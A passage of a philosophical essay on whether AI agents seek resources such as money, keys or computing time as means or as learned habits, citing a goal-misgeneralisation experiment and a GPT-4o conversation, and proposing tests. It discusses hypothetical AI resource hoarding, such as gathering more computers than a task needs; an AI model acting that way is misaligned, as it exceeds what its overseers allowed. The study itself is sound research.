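Some machines may have no settled final goals. Tarsney gives the example of systems built around a language model, which plan how to achieve whatever objective a user types in. Between users, such a system may have no use for money. The company that runs it does, because it expects more customers and can't predict what they will ask for. If the system saved money for later users, it might only be carrying out the company's goal, or it might have learned to care about those users itself. If it had neither goal and didn't care what happened next, it would have no reason to save anything, like the agent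 who didn't mind being bored.

### Telling a means from a habit

A machine may gather resources without reasoning about them as means. Thorstad describes an experiment, published in 2022, in which Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, the agent collected them and ignored the chests.

During training, an observer would probably have said that the agent wanted keys in order to open chests. But keys are useless without chests, so its later behaviour can't have been a sensible way of getting chests open. One could say that it had come to want keys for themselves, as Mill thought people come to want money, or that training had left it with a habit, but we can't tell which from the result alone.

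Thorstad thinks language models are less likely to make this mistake, because any current one could explain why it is wrong to collect keys and ignore the chests. But being able to explain a mistake is weak evidence that a model would avoid it. People in Hsee's experiment earned too many chocolates, even though they could surely have explained why it was pointless to earn ones they would have to leave behind.

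He also asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and said that its goal would be to save lives. This suggests that it understood what a person who gave it that aim would want. But this was a single conversation with a model that he calls far from the best, and the model had no way to give anyone tumours. The conversation doesn't show whether a system working on a long task would gather more computers than it needed.

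To test whether an AI agent seeks a resource as a means, experimenters could let it earn extra computing time during a task and vary whether the time would help. If it earned just as much when the time was useless, that would be evidence against its seeking the time as a means. They could also tell it that another task would follow without saying what the task was. An agent that then saved more computing time would be acting like a person who saves money before knowing what it will be for, though it might only be imitating the saving described in its training data.
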